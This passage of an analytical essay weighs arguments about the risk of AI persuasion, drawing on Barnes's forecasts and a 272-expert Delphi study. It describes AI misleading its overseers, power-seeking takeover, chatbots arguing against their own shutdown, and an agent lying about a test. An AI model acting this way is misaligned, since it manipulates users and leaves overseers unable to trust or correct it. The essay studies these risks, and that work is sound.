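### Evolved resistance to strangers

The third argument is about human nature:

1. People who were easy to manipulate did worse than people who were not, so evolution favoured resistance.
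2. Therefore a stranger can't easily get people to change important behaviour in a short conversation.
3. Therefore strong machine persuasion is unlikely.

Barnes accepts the second step but not the third. She also mentions a failed attempt at extreme persuasion, the CIA's MKUltra programme, though she doubts it was a careful test. The large experiments on political persuasion don't contradict her, because moving 10 points on an opinion scale after nine minutes with a chatbot is not the same as leaving a marriage or giving away one's savings.

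The first premise supports only a modest claim. Evolution presumably also favoured people who were good at manipulating others, so resistance would have had to keep up with manipulation and might never have become complete. Barnes thinks we should expect few easy ways to manipulate people, but there could still be difficult ones. AI developers can look for those by testing messages on millions of people, which no ancestral manipulator could do.

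Between the second and third steps, "persuasion" changes from meaning a short attempt by someone the target doesn't trust to meaning influence of any length from any source. The argument needs the unstated premise that AI will remain a stranger to the people it tries to persuade. *Artificial Influence* gives a reason to doubt this, since increasingly humanlike systems may form lasting relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result.

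*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will be in your interest, and that the hard part will be noticing when something it has told you is wrong. This differs from the usual picture of a salesman trying to talk you into something. Suppose an assistant has been right about your taxes, your boiler and your daughter's rash. You then have good reason to listen when it tells you which of two laws to support. Being suspicious of pushy strangers wouldn't protect you, because you already know the assistant and it isn't pressuring you.

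Barnes tried to forecast three kinds of persuasive AI, including a similar assistant. It earns trust by being right about things the user can check, and the user then relies on it for things they can't. She gave it a 30 per cent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI that can make long-term strategic plans. She gave the same chance to a companion that influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. She gave a 15 per cent chance to an AI that could win the trust of half the people who talked to it, even after a warning that it might lie to them. She called these numbers "very made-up", but she thought AI was less likely to overcome people's suspicion than to gain influence over people who weren't suspicious.

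An obvious reply to the worry about trusted assistants is that presidents and ministers already depend on advisers who know more than they do and have interests of their own. Democracies have survived this, perhaps partly because a minister hears from several advisers who disagree. The comparison is much less reassuring if the same model summarises the documents, drafts the options and advises the other ministers too. The reply is stronger if governments use several models whose errors differ.

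The evolutionary argument is a reason to doubt that propaganda from strangers will suddenly become irresistible, but it barely applies to belief drift, because people have little reason to resist a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Whether society can adapt

The fourth argument is about what belongs in a list of catastrophic risks:

1. Societies can notice harmful persuasion and respond to it.
2. The harm is therefore limited or reversible.
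3. Catastrophic risks are those that society can't put right afterwards.
4. Therefore persuasion is not a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people might no longer want to respond. Four years earlier, Barnes thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which whoever controlled the most persuasive systems could take over any attempt to check whether AI was truthful. But she thought people who had already adopted trustworthy AI assistants might be safe, because the assistants could filter out manipulation. Whether society can adapt may therefore depend on whether trustworthy assistants spread before highly persuasive systems do.

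In the first premise, "persuasion" means influence that other people can see and answer, such as a propaganda campaign in a country with a free press. But the conclusion also covers influence that outsiders can't see. If a model misleads the staff who approve its release, the public has nothing to respond to until the consequences appear, and some may be impossible to undo.

The argument also depends on persuasion leaving the means of responding intact. Damage to societal epistemics is, by definition, damage to those means. If people's values changed instead, so that most preferred AI companions to friends and were content with that, they would see nothing to correct, and a government that tried to reverse the change would be overruling its citizens.

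To see how a chatbot might take part in such a debate, one of Barnes's commenters asked GPT-3, a very early model, five times for its opinion of an imaginary bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. It supported regulation twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. The commenter suspected that companies wouldn't have to tell chatbots to plead against being shut down, because chatbots would pick up such pleas from public discussion and training would then encourage whichever replies earned rewards. Five replies can't show that this will happen, but people who ask a chatbot about a law on chatbots are getting advice from a product whose maker has a stake in that law.

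### Who puts which threat first

Researchers who worry about takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, tend to judge a threat by its worst outcome. Barnes wrote that once AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level, attention should probably turn to power-seeking, because then "manipulation is just one tool an agent might use to accumulate power". She expected that a key problem in such scenarios would be the difficulty of training an AI to be honest with its developers. People who hold this view have reason to prioritize the threat of AI misleading its overseers.

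Those who put propaganda first often point out that it requires no new technology. Weinberger called persuasion by hostile actors "a tale as old as civilization itself". An anonymous expert in the Delphi study of AI risks argued similarly for worrying about election misinformation and AI scams, which "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". But some misinformation specialists, including Simon, Altay and Mercier, are sceptical.

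The FAR.AI talk, an example of concern about present harm to users, starts its case for urgency with people who have already been hurt. Someone who reasons this way can accept that a takeover would be far worse and still put current users first, because there are victims to study and products that companies could change this year.

Gradual loss of human influence is harder to illustrate with an individual victim. Kulveit and colleagues consider it one of their main concerns because it could happen without any AI seeking power, so preventing a takeover would not be enough. Another expert in the Delphi study chose loss of human agency as a top concern and expected people to neglect it until society depended too heavily on AI agents to switch them off. The expert thought the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years, even if those outcomes came later. But Barnes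 had the impression that most past alarms about epistemic decline were wrong, and she wanted stronger evidence before accepting a new one.

These people could agree about every experiment and still rank the threats differently. Someone who ranks them by the worst possible outcome will look for different evidence than someone who ranks them by the harm already visible. They may also change their minds, as Barnes did between writing her essay and publishing it.

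### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* allows a rough comparison across a larger group. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming no extra precautions and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable ones. Every expert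 could also pick up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns.

The table shows the categories closest to the five threats. The "chance of catastrophe" is the experts' average estimate, assuming no extra precautions unless otherwise noted.

| Category in the study | Nearest threat | Experts who said they knew the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Disinformation and propaganda | 96 | A top concern for 22.1% |
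| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Misleading overseers | 125 | Chance of catastrophe about 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| False or misleading information | Belief drift, loosely | 71 | Severity 3.44 out of 5; chance of catastrophe 12.8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Companions and belief drift | 111 | Eighth among top concerns, twentieth by severity |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Societal epistemics | 112 | A top concern for 21.6% |
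| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Several | 120 | Severity 3.49 out of 5; chance of catastrophe 21.5%, or 12% with precautions |

If experts had picked three risks at random, each category would have been a top concern for 12.5 per cent of them. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were well above that level, though behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the concentration of power (23.5 per cent). Overreliance ranked much higher as a concern than it did by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have weighed something the severity scale missed, or that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more striking.

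Quoting the 21.5 per cent figure as the risk from AI persuasion would be a mistake, because the "dangerous capabilities" category includes persuasion and deception, but also hacking, designing weapons and building better AI. One expert justified a high rating by pointing to drone warfare in Ukraine. We can't tell from the figure how much of the risk the experts attributed to persuasion.

Some experts also merged threats that the study had separated. The "false or misleading information" category covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, and the researchers showed every expert that definition. One expert still justified a high rating by citing the cost of scams, which are deliberate and had their own category.

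The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from false information, but individual answers varied far more. If all 71 experts who knew the subject answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. With an average of only 12.8 per cent, this means many experts gave low figures and a few gave very high ones.

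The experts' written reasons also differed. One doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable to AI misinformation, because people already see so much misinformation that more may add little harm. Another could not think of an affordable measure that would work at the necessary scale. The researchers found that opinions differed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misaligned AI.

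The estimates may also be too high overall. The researchers note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The study is better evidence of how these specialists compare the risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Disagreements that remain

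Some disputes, such as those about severity, would continue even if everyone used the same definitions. Two people discussing models that mislead their overseers may disagree about whether the worst likely result is a faulty product or human extinction, and they have no record of similar cases to consult. They may also value outcomes differently, which no experiment on persuasion could settle. The Delphi scale put lasting authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but the researchers acknowledge that it may belong closer to 100 million.

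Reversibility is partly a question of fact. The effects of single conversations fade, but Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if the person keeps coming back. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift then settles at about 16.7 points after each conversation and 6.7 points just before the next, and lasts as long as the conversations continue. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which may well be false. Researchers could test this by repeating the conversations for a year, but that wouldn't show whether a society could recover after its newspapers had closed.

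People also disagree about how much technical work can help. Barnes thought protection against manipulative systems would probably require progress on alignment. She was most hopeful about ways to distinguish systems that manipulate from those that inform, and about truthful AI that could filter what people read. She doubted teaching people to resist persuasion would work on a large scale. Truthful AI would help the engineer whose agent lied about a test, but it would help less with belief drift, since a chatbot can mislead a user by telling him only the true facts that please him.

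Another commenter on Barnes's essay thought philosophy would be the hardest case. You can ask raters whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether it is correct. The same is true of advice about how much someone owes their friends. Even Barnes worried that efforts to make AI truthful could lock in the biases of the people who decide what counts as true. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, adds that problems rooted in competition or the replacement of human work may need competition policy and protection for workers as well as guardrails on models.

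The last disagreement is about who should act. For nearly all the risks in the Delphi study, experts gave the developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and usually gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3. But some experts strongly disagreed. One held the companies that deploy AI mainly responsible for the loss of a shared reality, because they choose the default settings and decide what to promote. Another, writing about loss of human agency, put the main responsibility on the user. A third objected to making regulators responsible for fraud, comparing this to blaming judges for crime.

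The researchers consider disagreements about responsibility largely normative, meaning more data wouldn't resolve them. Two people could agree on exactly how a chatbot convinced the hobbyist that his theory of physics was right. One might still think the company should have made the chatbot less agreeable, and the other that the hobbyist should have shown his theory to a physicist.
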